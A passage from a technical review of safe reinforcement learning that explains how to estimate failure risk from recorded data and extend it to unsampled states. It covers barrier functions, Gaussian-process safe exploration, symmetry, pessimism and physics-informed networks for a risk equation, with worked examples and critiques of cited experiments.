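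*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) avoids untried actions altogether while training a *barrier function*, a function of the state that is positive where the controller can keep the machine safe. The controller rejects actions that would make the function's value fall too quickly. The method learns this function from recordings, using the discounted margin equation without the maximum over actions. Ordinary regression on the recorded actions would estimate the safety of the policy that made the recordings, which may be much less safe than the machine could be. The method therefore uses *expectile regression*, which penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If half the recorded steps from similar states lead to a value of 0 and half to a value of 1, ordinary regression gives 0.5 and an expectile at level 0.9 gives 0.9.

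This answer is sensible if the better results came from better actions, but 0.9 is too optimistic if they came from luck. The method therefore suits nearly deterministic machines better than very noisy ones.

Tayal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ground vehicle avoiding an obstacle, with 500 episodes and five random seeds. With their filter, 98.28 per cent of episodes were safe, compared with 48.92 per cent for the same imitation policy unfiltered. When they trained a barrier through a learned model of the dynamics, which can generate steps for actions outside the data, the safe share fell to 94.64 per cent and failures roughly tripled, from 1.72 to 5.36 per cent. They attribute this to unsupported actions, which is plausible, but the test does not separate the effect of those actions from ordinary errors in the learned model. The test also does not measure how accurate the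 filter's values are.

### When safe behaviour starves the critic

Deep reinforcement learning usually trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of recent steps. As a machine becomes safer, its buffer contains fewer failures. If the failure rate falls from one step in 100 to one in 100,000, a buffer of a million steps goes from about 10,000 failures to about ten. With so few failures to learn from, the critic may assign a low risk to the dangerous actions that a filter has to recognise.

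Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, studied a version of this in filters for robots that work from camera images. Earlier methods trained the critic on steps taken by a safety policy designed only to avoid failure. In use, the filter had to evaluate the actions of a different policy, which was carrying out a task. A policy that avoids spilling a bag of sweets may never grasp the bag, so the critic's training data contain almost none of the actions it will have to evaluate.

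As a remedy, Nakamura and colleagues filled half the buffer with runs from the safety policy and half with runs from a task-oriented policy. They tested this on a robot arm that held an open bag of sweets and followed an unsafe lifting motion. The filter trained without mixed data produced erratic actions and let the bag spill in 20 per cent of trials. They report fewer violations with mixed data, but they plot only ten runs per method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

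In a second experiment, with a learned task policy and 20 trials from each of three starting positions, the full method had no spills and completed 80 per cent of the lifts. A simpler filter that switches to the safety policy also had no spills but completed 38 per cent. This test is larger than the first, but it doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the data, because it compared types of filter and ways of training the margin. Mixing also means that the critic's values no longer describe the safety policy alone, since both the current action and the next one come from the task policy in the task-oriented runs.

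### Practical checks

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can compute the concentrability coefficient exactly from data when it depends on an unknown best policy. A similar problem arises with a known policy that has never run on the machine, because nobody knows how often it would visit each state. Several rougher checks are possible.

The most direct check follows the way the critic learns. For each recorded step, it takes the state the step led to and the action the policy would choose there, then searches the data for similar pairs. In the example of A and B, this shows that half the steps from A lead to a state without data. Matching the state and action together is important because a data set may contain 10,000 steps near a hazard and 10,000 at full throttle but none at full throttle near the hazard.

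A second check, if the visiting frequencies can be estimated, is the *effective sample size*. Each recorded step is weighted by the ratio in the earlier table, and the square of the sum of the weights is divided by the sum of their squares. For 10,000 steps in the proportions shown there, the result is about 1,250. The ten steps near the hazard, with a weight of 80 each, make up only 8 per cent of the total weight but 83 per cent of the sum of squares. The effective sample size does not reflect the missing fourth pair, because a pair with no records adds nothing to either sum. The gap does show in the total weight, which should be about 10,000 but is only 9,800. The missing 2 per cent is the fourth pair's share of the policy's steps.

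Failures need their own count for each region and type of failure. A recorded crash counts once, however many times the system trains on it. If a region has n independent steps and no failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n per step. With 3,000 such steps, the limit is 0.1 per cent per step, so a policy that spends 100 steps in the region could still have an almost 10 per cent risk of failure.

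If a simulator is available, or safe tests are possible, the critic's error can be measured at increasing distances from the data. Testing on randomly withheld states is not enough, because they lie among the training states. It is better to withhold a whole region, estimate the true risk there from full-length runs, and group the results by distance to the nearest training example. For the critic that stays level inside distance 2, the results would be:

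| Distance from the data | Estimated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.135 |
| 1.5 | 0.018 | 0.368 |

This critic's average error over all starting distances from 0.5 to 10 is below 0.02, even though it underestimates the risk close to the hazard by a factor of twenty. The grouping depends on a sensible measure of distance, which has to include actions as well as states. Metres and metres per second need scaling before they can be combined, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between two camera images is a poor predictor of how differently the machine will behave.

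The last check is to train several critics and see where they disagree. This *ensemble disagreement* is useful when the error comes from having too few samples. In Wang, Foster and Kakade's hard case, the standard least-squares estimate is right on average but has enormous variance when the horizon is long, so critics fitted to separate data sets would differ widely.

Disagreement among critics fails to reveal missing data when all the critics extrapolate in the same way. Suppose five critics each estimate the risk at distance 2 from their own 100,000 runs of the drifting point, and each uses that estimate for anything closer. At distance 1 they will all give about 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.0004, while the true risk is 0.135. Shared training targets can also cause false agreement. If all five critics learn the value of A from the same estimate for B, their estimates for A will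 be close whatever the true risk at B is, so each critic needs its own targets as well as its own starting weights.

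## Choosing an assumption that reaches beyond the data

Recordings can inform us about an unsampled state only if some assumption, called a *structural prior*, connects it to sampled ones. Five critics that all give a risk of 0.018 at distance 1 share an assumption that nobody chose, that the risk stops rising once the distance falls below 2. Engineers who choose a prior deliberately can at least compare it with what they know about the machine.

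Researchers who study safe exploration say plainly that it requires an assumption that reaches beyond the data. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the search for safe settings of an unknown function "clearly a hopeless task" without assumptions. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, give as a reason that even a slight change of policy in a discontinuous system can lead to drastically different behaviour.

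*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires prior knowledge to be broad enough to include the true dynamics and specific enough to certify at least one safe policy. Either condition is easy to meet alone, but broadening an assumption to make it more likely to be true also reduces what it can certify, and an assumption that permits any behaviour certifies nothing.

### Smoothness

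Suppose the safety margin at a sampled state is 1.0, and engineers know that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. This maximum rate of change is the *Lipschitz constant*. The margin can't reach zero within a distance of 0.5, so every state closer than that is safe. If the measurement may be wrong by 0.2, we can rely on a margin of only 0.8, and the distance within which we can guarantee safety shrinks to 0.4.

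The certified region can grow in steps. With exact measurements, the machine can safely move 0.3 from the first state to a point where the margin must be at least 0.4. If it measures a margin of 0.9 there, it can certify another 0.45, extending the region to 0.75 from the first state. The margins and steps get smaller near the edge of the safe set, until the remaining margin is no larger than the measurement error. A safe area behind a wide unsafe strip is never certified. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with a given measurement accuracy can certify anything beyond the set it can reach in this way.

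This rule works well for margins but less well for probabilities, because risk is often nearly flat far from a hazard and steep close to it. For the point that drifts away from its hazard, the risk over ten time units changes fastest right beside the hazard, by up to 2 per unit of distance. Applying that slope from distance 2, where the risk is 0.018, gives an upper limit of 0.218 at distance 1.9, about ten times the true risk. At distance 1.5 the limit is above 1 and therefore useless.

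The logarithm of the risk also changes by about 2 per unit of distance, but at a nearly constant rate. Applying the rule to the logarithm gives a limit at distance 1 of 0.018 × e², or about 0.135, which equals the true risk. The runs beyond distance 2 would show this rate, but they can't show that it continues at shorter distances.

### Growing a safe region with Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Its *kernel* specifies how closely the function's values at two points are related, and this relationship usually weakens with distance. Given measurements at some points, the process provides a best guess and a standard deviation for the value at every other point.

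In one example, a Gaussian process has a prior mean of zero, a standard deviation of 1, a bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 1, and one exact measurement of 1.0. A point counts as safe if the best guess minus two standard deviations is above zero. At distance 0.4 from the measurement, the best guess is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.38, so the lower limit is 0.15 and the point counts as safe. At distance 0.5, the lower limit is −0.06 and the point does not qualify. At distance 3, the process has almost completely returned to its prior. The certified region extends 0.47 from the measurement, and setting the length scale to 2 would double that distance without any new data.

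Sui and colleagues use such a process in their SafeOpt algorithm. It starts from a few settings already known to be safe and measures only settings it has certified. It tries the setting with the widest uncertainty among those that might enlarge the certified set or be the best. It then certifies new settings by combining the lower limits with a Lipschitz constant. If the assumptions hold, there is a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent, that every setting it tries is safe. That figure is the confidence in the whole search, not the probability that the machine is safe from any particular state.

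SafeOpt suits problems in which each trial starts afresh, such as choosing how to stimulate a patient's spinal cord without causing pain. A moving machine must also be able to get back from the states it visits. For example, the floor of a crater may be level enough for a rover to drive on, but the rover may be unable to climb out. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore require a state to be safe, reachable through safe states and connected to a safe return route.

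They tested this on a model of 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, with a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. Within 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe slope. A version that ignored the return route soon got stuck.

The rover test used much looser settings than the theorem requires. The theorem's parameter β controls the width of the confidence intervals. For a failure probability of 1 per cent after 100 measurements, the formula for β gives more than 230,000, even with its term for the information in the data set to 1. Turchetta and colleagues used 2, which makes the intervals over 300 times narrower. They also tuned the kernel's settings to get both safety and good exploration. The theorem therefore didn't cover the test, which is evidence only that looser settings can work on one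 piece of terrain.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how often such shortcuts can lead to unsafe choices. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, using a valid Lipschitz constant but setting the intervals at two standard deviations, a common rule of thumb. The algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs, but in none when the intervals came from a valid formula.

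But the valid formula needs an upper limit on the function's *norm*, a number that measures how large and how wiggly the function is relative to the kernel. When Fiedler and colleagues entered a quarter of the true value, 1,338 repetitions were unsafe, although the formula should have allowed at most about 100. They know of no way to derive a numerical limit on the norm from realistic knowledge about a machine. Choosing a very large limit instead can make the intervals so wide that exploration stops.

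Their alternative checks safety using only the Lipschitz constant and the largest possible measurement error, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose the next setting to try. If both numbers are right, every setting it tries is safe. An engineer is more likely to know how fast a margin can change than to know a norm. But the constant still has to come from outside the experiment, because measuring it would require trying settings not yet known to be safe.

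*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that methods like SafeOpt can't currently be made reliably safe in practice as long as they depend on a norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Any such estimate still needs an assumption about how the function behaves between samples, because the data wouldn't show a narrow spike there.

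Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Gaussian process to learn the errors in an approximate model of a machine's motion. Their safety check uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If this quantity falls at every step from every state below some energy level, a machine that starts below that level stays below it and settles at the target.

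Suppose the energy is 4.0 now and the model predicts 3.5 after the next step. If the prediction may be off by up to 0.3, the energy must still fall, so the state passes the check. With an error of up to 0.6, the energy could rise to 4.1, so the state fails. Measurements at safe states reduce the uncertainty, so more states pass and the certified region grows.

In a simulation, this method improved a controller for balancing a pendulum without ever letting it fall. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one. Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the theoretical interval width with a fixed value of 2. Their check has to cover a grid of states, so it becomes impractical as the number of dimensions rises.

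### Symmetry

Assuming symmetry allows a risk estimate from one sampled state to be applied to all its symmetrical counterparts. Suppose a car on a straight, flat road is half a metre left of the lane's centre, points 3 degrees to the left and steers 2 degrees to the right. Its mirror image is half a metre right of the centre, points 3 degrees to the right and steers 2 degrees to the left. If the whole situation is symmetrical, the car is equally likely to leave the lane in both cases, so runs from the left side can be used to estimate the risk on the right.

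A state and its mirror image carry the same risk if mirrored actions in mirrored states lead to mirrored next states with the same probabilities, the safe set is its own mirror image, and the policy chooses mirrored actions. We can show this by working backwards from the end of the horizon. With no steps left, the two states are equally safe. If every mirrored pair is equally safe with a given number of steps left, every pair is also equally safe with one more, because each value is an average over matching next states. The condition on the policy is unnecessary if we want the risk under the safest possible policy, since every policy has a mirror image that does equally well.

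A steady current can break the symmetry even when the map is symmetrical. A boat three units east of a pier, in an eastward current of speed 1, is in the same situation as the earlier drifting point and has a risk of 0.0025 over ten time units. The mirrored boat, three units west of the pier, drifts towards it and has a risk of 0.99. A worn tyre, or a policy trained mostly on left turns, can break a car's symmetry less obviously.

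Shifts in position can be used in the same way as reflections. If risk depends only on the distance to a wall, runs near one wall can inform estimates for every similar wall, and the critic needs only that distance as input instead of the positions of both the system and the wall.

The drifting point also has a scaling symmetry. Halving its distance from the hazard, doubling its drift speed and dividing the horizon by four leaves the risk unchanged. Runs of 2.5 time units from distance 1.5 at speed 2 therefore measure the risk over ten time units from distance 3 at speed 1. Engineers use the same idea when they test a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. The symmetry extends short runs to a longer horizon, provided that someone can change the drift speed without changing the noise.

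A symmetry assumption lets a system estimate risk in states very far from its data, but only if those states are symmetric copies of sampled ones. If no recorded run comes within distance 2 of a hazard on either side, mirroring the data adds no runs within that distance.

### Pessimism

A designer who has no good way of estimating the risk in an unfamiliar state can treat it as high. If a pessimistic critic assigns a risk of 1 to the unrecorded state B from the earlier example, it assigns 0.5 to A, because half the runs from A lead to B and the rest are safe. The true risk at A is 0.2, but the critic would assign 0.5 even if B were almost perfectly safe. The 0.5 is a valid upper limit that doesn't rely on a guess about B, but it isn't an estimate of the risk.

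Such limits quickly become useless as the horizon grows. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of entering an unrecorded state, the limit is 40 per cent after ten steps and 92 per cent after fifty, even if the recorded states carry no risk.

*Conservative critics* usually apply a milder version. They add a term to the training loss that raises the estimated risk, or lowers the estimated value, of actions outside the data. Because the designer chooses the strength of this term, the output is neither a guaranteed upper limit on risk nor a measured probability.

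*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) applies pessimism to whole states. Its method, SafeQIL, learns from 40 runs of a person doing a task safely, without direct information about the safety rules. A second network estimates the probability p that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones. The more unfamiliar the state, the more a penalty of log p replaces the task reward. The penalty is −0.7 for p = 0.5 and −4.6 for p = 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the critic from assigning an unfamiliar state a higher value than a comparable demonstrated one, so that the policy doesn't favor states whose high reward is only a guess.

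On four simulated tasks, they compared it with an ordinary learner that ignores safety. The cost in this table is the number of safety violations, and the human demonstrators had none.

| Task | Cost, ordinary learner | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, ordinary learner | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circling | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
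| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL cut violations by 30 to 93 per cent, but it lost more than half the reward on every task and ended with negative reward on two. People earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks without any violations, so safety alone doesn't explain the lost reward.

The tests of individual parts give mixed support for the design. On the goal task, removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing the cap on their value lowered the average cost to 29 but made it vary much more between the three training seeds, so the cap may help consistency more than safety. Nearly all the methods compared generally did worse with more demonstrations, which Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute to the demonstrator's strategy changing between sessions.

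Falling back on a trusted policy is another form of pessimism, with a similar drawback. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a method that switches to a safe policy when the learned model is too uncertain, and notes that this can rule out safe actions. That may be acceptable for a safety filter, but a tester who needs a probability learns little from a critic that rates everything unfamiliar as dangerous.

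### Known dynamics

The strongest of these assumptions is that the laws of motion are known, because they fix how the risk in one state depends on the risk in nearby states. In 0.01 time units, the drifting point moves outwards by 0.01, and the noise moves it by about 0.1 in either direction. From distance 1, it ends up near 1.11 or 0.91. The chances of ever reaching the hazard from those two distances are 0.109 and 0.162, and their average, 0.135, is the risk at distance 1.

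This relation must hold at every distance, including where no one has recorded a run. A constant function satisfies it too, so we also need to use the fact that the risk is 1 at the hazard and almost zero far away. Together with the relation, these two values determine the risk everywhere. The critic that stays level at 0.018 inside distance 2 can't be right, because it would have to jump to 1 at the hazard.

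The risk equation expresses the same relation for continuous time and a limited horizon. It applies to every state and horizon for which the laws hold. The laws have to include the strength of the noise and the policy's actions, and an error in them can make the estimated risk wrong everywhere.

A learning system can also use physics without using it to estimate risk. *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) builds physics into the policy, the reward and the design of the networks. Its system, Phy-DRL, starts from a simplified linear model of the machine. It chooses each action by adding a learned correction to the output of a fixed control rule calculated from this model.

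For the reward, they use the model to define a *safety envelope*, a region inside the safe set, and a quantity that is 0 at the target and 1 at the envelope's edge. The reward compares the model's one-step prediction of this quantity with its actual value. With one of their constants set to 0.9, the prediction from anywhere in the envelope is at most 0.9. So if the actual value never exceeds the prediction by more than 0.1, it never exceeds 1, and the machine stays inside the envelope.

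Cao and colleagues also remove network connections that contradict known physics. In their example, the throttle command that keeps a car's wheels from slipping depends on the car's forward speed and angular velocity but not on its *yaw*, the direction it points, so they cut the connection from yaw to throttle. This makes the policy invariant to yaw, so experience gained while driving north also applies to driving east.

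On a simulated four-legged robot, Phy-DRL stayed in the safe set in all four tests on snowy and wet ground, but it stayed in the smaller safety envelope only in the two tests with more moderate speed commands. A purely data-driven controller broke the safety limits in all four, despite ten times as many training steps. This is good evidence that physics can make a controller safer. But nothing in the system estimates the probability of failure from an unvisited state, and its safety guarantee depends on the reward condition holding throughout the envelope. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that checking this condition would require tests covering the whole envelope, including states the system has never sampled.

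They also write that no compact governing equation is available for a critic, because its value depends on unknown future rewards. This is too general, because although the rewards in a single future run are unknown, their average satisfies an equation whenever the policy and the dynamics are known. Phy-DRL assumes that part of the dynamics is unknown, so it has no exact equation. When the dynamics are known, the risk equation is such an equation for the safety probability.

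A designer can combine these assumptions, for example by using known dynamics where engineers have tested them and pessimism everywhere else. They need very different knowledge and fail in different ways:

| Assumption | Required knowledge | Reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness, using a maximum slope | The largest rate of change and the largest measurement error | The margin divided by the slope, then outwards in steps | A slope set too low certifies unsafe states; one set too high stops the growth |
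| Smoothness, using a Gaussian process | The kernel, the noise and a limit on the function's norm | A fraction of a length scale, then outwards in steps | Intervals that are too narrow certify unsafe states |
| Symmetry | A transformation that preserves the dynamics, the safe set and the policy | All copies of sampled states, however distant | Wind, wear or a lopsided policy makes the copies differ |
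| Pessimism | Which states and actions the data cover | Everywhere, but only as a limit or a penalty | The machine avoids safe states and loses reward |
| Known dynamics in the value estimate | The laws of motion, the noise, the policy and the risk at the boundaries | Every state and horizon for which the laws hold | Wrong dynamics give a wrong risk, even where the equation is solved exactly |
| Known dynamics in the policy, reward or network | An approximate model of the machine | Safer behaviour, but no estimate of risk | With a poor model, no policy may be able to keep the machine in the envelope |

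## Deriving the risk equation and training on short runs

A machine that is still safe can only fail later through the states it enters next, so its risk now equals its average risk a moment later. The earlier check of this relation, for the drifting point at distance 1, ignored the time limit. Including the remaining time gives a differential equation that holds for every horizon. A network can learn from that equation even in states that no recorded run has reached.

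### From one short step to an equation

Let R(a, T) be the drifting point's risk from distance a with time T remaining. After a short time h, the drift has moved the point outwards by h, the noise has moved it by about √h in one direction or the other, and the remaining time is T − h. Unless the point is so close to the hazard that it could hit it during this step,

R(a, T) = ½ R(a + h + √h, T − h) + ½ R(a + h − √h, T − h)

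To turn this into a statement about a single point, we approximate the risk at each nearby point using the rates of change at (a, T). If the distance changes by a small amount d,

R(a + d, T − h) ≈ R + d ∂R/∂a + ½ d² ∂²R/∂a² − h ∂R/∂T

Here ∂R/∂a is the slope, or the change in risk per unit of distance. The curvature, ∂²R/∂a², is the rate at which the slope itself changes, and ∂R/∂T is the growth in risk per unit of extra time. On average over the two outcomes, d is h and d² is h + h². The h² is negligible when h is small. The two copies of R cancel, and dividing by h leaves the risk equation for the running example:

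∂R/∂T = ∂R/∂a + ½ ∂²R/∂a²

The squared term would vanish for smooth motion, but it remains here because noise is much larger than drift over a short step. If h is 0.0001, the drift moves the point by 0.0001 and the noise moves it by 0.01, whose square is 0.0001, the same size as the drift.

We can check the result against the exact formula for the risk. From distance 3 with one time unit left, the risk grows by 0.00040 per unit of extra time. On the right-hand side of the equation, the drift term is −0.00038 and the noise term is 0.00078, which also add up to 0.00040. The drift lowers the risk by carrying the point away from the hazard. The noise raises it because the risk curve is steeper on the hazard's side, so a push towards the hazard adds more risk than an equal push away removes.

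The equation also lets us use short runs to estimate risk over longer horizons. Suppose runs of one time unit have given us the risk at every distance for T = 1. The right-hand side then gives the rate at which the risk grows with T. From distance 3, the risk should rise from 0.000088 at T = 1 to about 0.000128 at T = 1.1. The exact value is 0.000133, and smaller steps reduce the error. By repeating the calculation at every distance for each step, we can continue to T = 10 without any run longer than one time unit.

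A machine with several state variables has a drift term for each one:

∂R/∂T = Σᵢ fᵢ ∂R/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ ∂²R/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Here fᵢ is the average speed at which the variable xᵢ changes under the policy's action, and Dᵢⱼ describes how strongly the noise acts on each variable and jointly on each pair. *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation* (Wang and Nakahira, 2023) calls the first sum convection and the second diffusion. Equations of this type also describe smoke drifting in the wind as it spreads out.

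### What happens at the edges

Many functions satisfy the equation, but only the risk also satisfies the conditions below. The *initial condition* is that the risk is 0 at every safe state when no time remains. The *edge condition* is that the risk is 1 at the boundary of the safe set for any remaining time. In the running example, the risk must also fall towards 0 at great distances. The safety probability is one minus the risk, so it satisfies the same equation, with 0 and 1 swapped in the conditions.

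Moving the boundary gives other useful probabilities. If the boundary is half a metre from an obstacle instead of at its surface, the solution is the probability of coming within half a metre of the obstacle. Wang and colleagues also use the equation for a system that starts outside the safe set, where it gives the probability of returning within the horizon. This probability is 0 when no time remains and 1 at the boundary.

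The initial and edge conditions conflict only at the boundary of the safe set at the end of the horizon. The risk there would have to jump between 0 and 1, which a smooth network can't reproduce. Hoshino and Nakahira replace the jump with a narrow ramp just inside the boundary. A run that ends on the ramp counts as only partly safe, so the estimated risk is slightly too high, but the error disappears as the ramp narrows.

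They also assume that the noise acts in every direction, so a system exactly on the boundary crosses it immediately, whichever way it was moving. Many real machines don't meet this assumption. For example, if noise acts only on a pendulum's speed, a pendulum at its limiting angle that is swinging back towards safety has a risk below 1. The edge condition should then apply only to states in which the system is moving outwards.

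### Adding the safest action

The equation so far describes a fixed policy. For the safest possible policy, the controller chooses at each moment the action whose next states have the highest average safety probability. Repeating the one-step argument with that choice gives

∂Ψ/∂T = maxᵤ { Σᵢ fᵢ(x, u) ∂Ψ/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ(x, u) ∂²Ψ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ }

where Ψ is the highest achievable safety probability and u is the action.

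Suppose the drifting point's controller can move it towards or away from the hazard at any speed up to 1. The safety probability rises with distance, so moving away at full speed always gives the largest drift term. Substituting that action gives the original equation. The risk of 0.0025 from distance 3 over ten time units is therefore the lowest any controller with this speed limit can achieve.

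The test system in Hoshino and Nakahira's 2024 paper has two variables. The first tends to return to zero, the second tends to run away from it, and the controller pushes the second with a force u between −1 and 1. The noise has strength 0.2 in both directions. The equation is

∂Ψ/∂T = (−x₁³ − x₂) ∂Ψ/∂x₁ + (x₁ + x₂) ∂Ψ/∂x₂ + |∂Ψ/∂x₂| + 0.02 (∂²Ψ/∂x₁² + ∂²Ψ/∂x₂²)

The absolute value comes from the maximisation. The controller should push at full force in whichever direction the safety probability rises. Only the two extreme forces matter, so Hoshino and Nakahira could restrict their controller to five forces without losing much.

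Maximising over actions makes the equation harder to learn from because the best action depends on the slope of the unknown solution. If a half-trained network has the wrong slope at some state, it selects the wrong action there, and training then enforces the equation for a worse policy.

### Turning the equation into a training loss

A *physics-informed network* takes a state and a remaining time as inputs and returns a probability. Its *residual* at a point is the amount by which it fails to satisfy the risk equation there. For the running example, this is ∂R/∂T − ∂R/∂a − ½ ∂²R/∂a². The training loss in Hoshino and Nakahira's method has three parts:

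L = L_data + λ L_residual + μ L_edge

The data loss is the mean squared error on recorded runs, measured against either observed failure rates or temporal-difference targets. The residual loss is the mean squared residual, and the edge loss is the mean squared error at the boundary of the safe set and at the end of the horizon. The weights λ and μ set the relative importance of the residual and edge losses.

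Three wrong answers for the drifting point show why both the equation and the edges matter. The table gives the size of each error at distance 1, except in the hazard column.

| Candidate for R(a, T) | Residual | Error at the hazard | Error with no time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−a) | 0.184 | 0 | 0.368 |
| exp(−2a) | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 0.018 everywhere | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The second candidate is the risk over an unlimited horizon, so it satisfies the equation and gives the correct value at the hazard, but it doesn't account for the time remaining. The constant also satisfies the equation but gives the wrong values at both boundaries.

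Computing the residual requires the slopes and curvatures of the network's output. Deep learning software computes them by *automatic differentiation*. A network is a chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative, and the software combines these derivatives using the chain rule. The result is exact apart from rounding, and the method doesn't require comparing neighbouring states. The software then differentiates the loss with respect to the network's weights to find how to adjust them.

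Many networks are made of straight-line pieces, so their curvature is zero almost everywhere and the noise term vanishes from the residual. Wang and colleagues, like Hoshino and Nakahira, therefore build their networks from the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function.

### Training points without runs

A *collocation point* is a state and remaining time at which training computes the residual. This requires the network and the formula for the dynamics at that point, but not putting a machine there or simulating what would happen next. The earlier simulation estimate from distance 3 over ten time units needed about 40,000 runs, while computing a residual at the same state and horizon takes a single evaluation of the network and its derivatives.

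The regions that these studies call unsampled therefore still receive training points, but no runs. The method covers them with evaluations of a known equation, which are easier to obtain than runs but have to reach the whole region of interest. Wang and Nakahira prove that if training enforces the equation in only part of the region, a flexible network can satisfy it there, fit the data, and still be wrong by any amount elsewhere. This is a worst-case result, like Corollary 1, which concerns networks trained on data alone. They note that a network may do well in practice even when trained this way.

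A collocation point is less informative than a set of runs from the same state, because runs measure the risk directly, while the residual at a collocation point only constrains how the estimate there relates to the estimates around it. The values have to spread inwards from the edges and from any sampled region. If training uses no points in a strip between the hazard and a state, the high risk at the hazard may never affect the estimate for that state.

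Collocation greatly reduces the computation needed for each training point, but a high-dimensional state space can still be hard to cover. Of a million random points in a twelve-dimensional space, only about 244 fall in a region that spans half the range of every variable. A region that spans a tenth of each range will almost certainly contain none.

An exact equation and complete boundary conditions together determine the risk, so runs are unnecessary in principle. For a system with few variables, a conventional solver can compute the risk on a grid. Hoshino and Nakahira put the usual limit at four or five state variables. Runs still help train a neural network, because training on the equation's residual alone can end at a nearly constant false solution. When the goal is to find the safest policy, runs also help find good actions.

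### Testing the equation beyond the recorded runs

Wang and colleagues tested their Physics-Informed Probability Estimator, or PIPE, on a point that starts outside the safe set and drifts towards it at speed 1 with unit noise. The set's boundary is at x = 2. The network had to estimate the chance that the point returns to the safe set within a given time.

The training data came only from starting positions between −10 and −4 and times up to 8. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each estimate, on a grid with a spacing of 0.4 in position and 1 in time. They then tested the network on positions from −10 to 2 and times up to 10. The data covered 40 per cent of this region and left out every starting position within 6 units of the boundary. The true probability reaches at most 0.82 in the sampled part but rises to 1 in the unsampled part.

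| Method | Mean absolute error over the whole region |
|---|---|
| Thin-plate spline | 0.092 |
| Network without the equation | 0.015 |
| PIPE | 0.003 |

The spline, a flexible smooth surface, matched its training data almost perfectly, so a poor fit does not explain its error. It was also the best of the five conventional fitting methods tested. Comparing the two networks is more informative, because it shows that adding the equation cut the error to a fifth of the plain network's. Even if all the error lay in the unsampled part, it would average only 0.025 there for the plain network and 0.005 for PIPE.

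PIPE's accuracy also compares well with the noise in its data. An estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.016 when the true probability is one half. The equation reduces such errors by requiring each estimate to be consistent with its neighbours under the same law of motion.

The result does not seem to depend on choosing one particular network. Wang and colleagues trained several designs, each from ten random starting points. The average error was 0.0048 with one hidden layer of 32 units, 0.0027 with two, and 0.0028 with three or four. Using 64 units per layer instead of 16 reduced the error only from 0.0027 to 0.0026, while the training time rose from 152 to 971 seconds.

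The two published accounts differ on how far PIPE had to extrapolate. In the 2023 paper, the training data include positions up to −2 and all times up to 10, so only a third of the test region is unsampled and PIPE does not have to extrapolate in time. Yet both papers report the same errors, 0.092 for the spline and 0.003 for PIPE, and the same errors for the slopes. At least one description of the training data is probably wrong, so the test is better evidence of extrapolation to new positions than to longer times.

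The printed loss also leaves unclear whether the network trained on the known boundary values, which affects how much of its success came from the equation alone. The loss has a data term and a residual term but no boundary term, even though the equation comes with boundary conditions. Data from positions below −4 could rule out a constant solution, but they contain no direct information about the boundary at 2.

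The test is also easy because it has one dimension, an exact model and mostly large probabilities. An average error of 0.003 is small when probabilities range from 0 to 1, but it is more than the running example's risk from distance 3, which is 0.0025.

### Slopes and sample efficiency

Controllers often need the slope of the risk, which shows the direction in which a small move would make the machine safer. Estimating the slope from simulations is difficult because it means subtracting two noisy probabilities and dividing by a small distance. If the probability is near one half and 1,000 runs start from each of two positions 0.4 apart, the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.056. If the positions are only 0.1 apart, the standard error rises to 0.22.

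In the drifting-point test, the average error in the slope was 0.0278 for simulation and 0.0006 for PIPE, about 46 times smaller. PIPE had no training data on slopes. It did well because the risk equation contains the slope and the curvature, so a network with badly wrong slopes can't keep the residual small over a wide region.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much more accurate PIPE's estimates are than the simulation data it trains on. This time the simulations covered the whole region, and the number of runs per estimate varied. They compared PIPE with the raw simulation results and with the same results after each was averaged with its neighbours. PIPE had the lowest percentage error for every number of runs. The improvement over averaging is useful evidence because averaging blurs real differences between neighbouring states, which the equation allows for.

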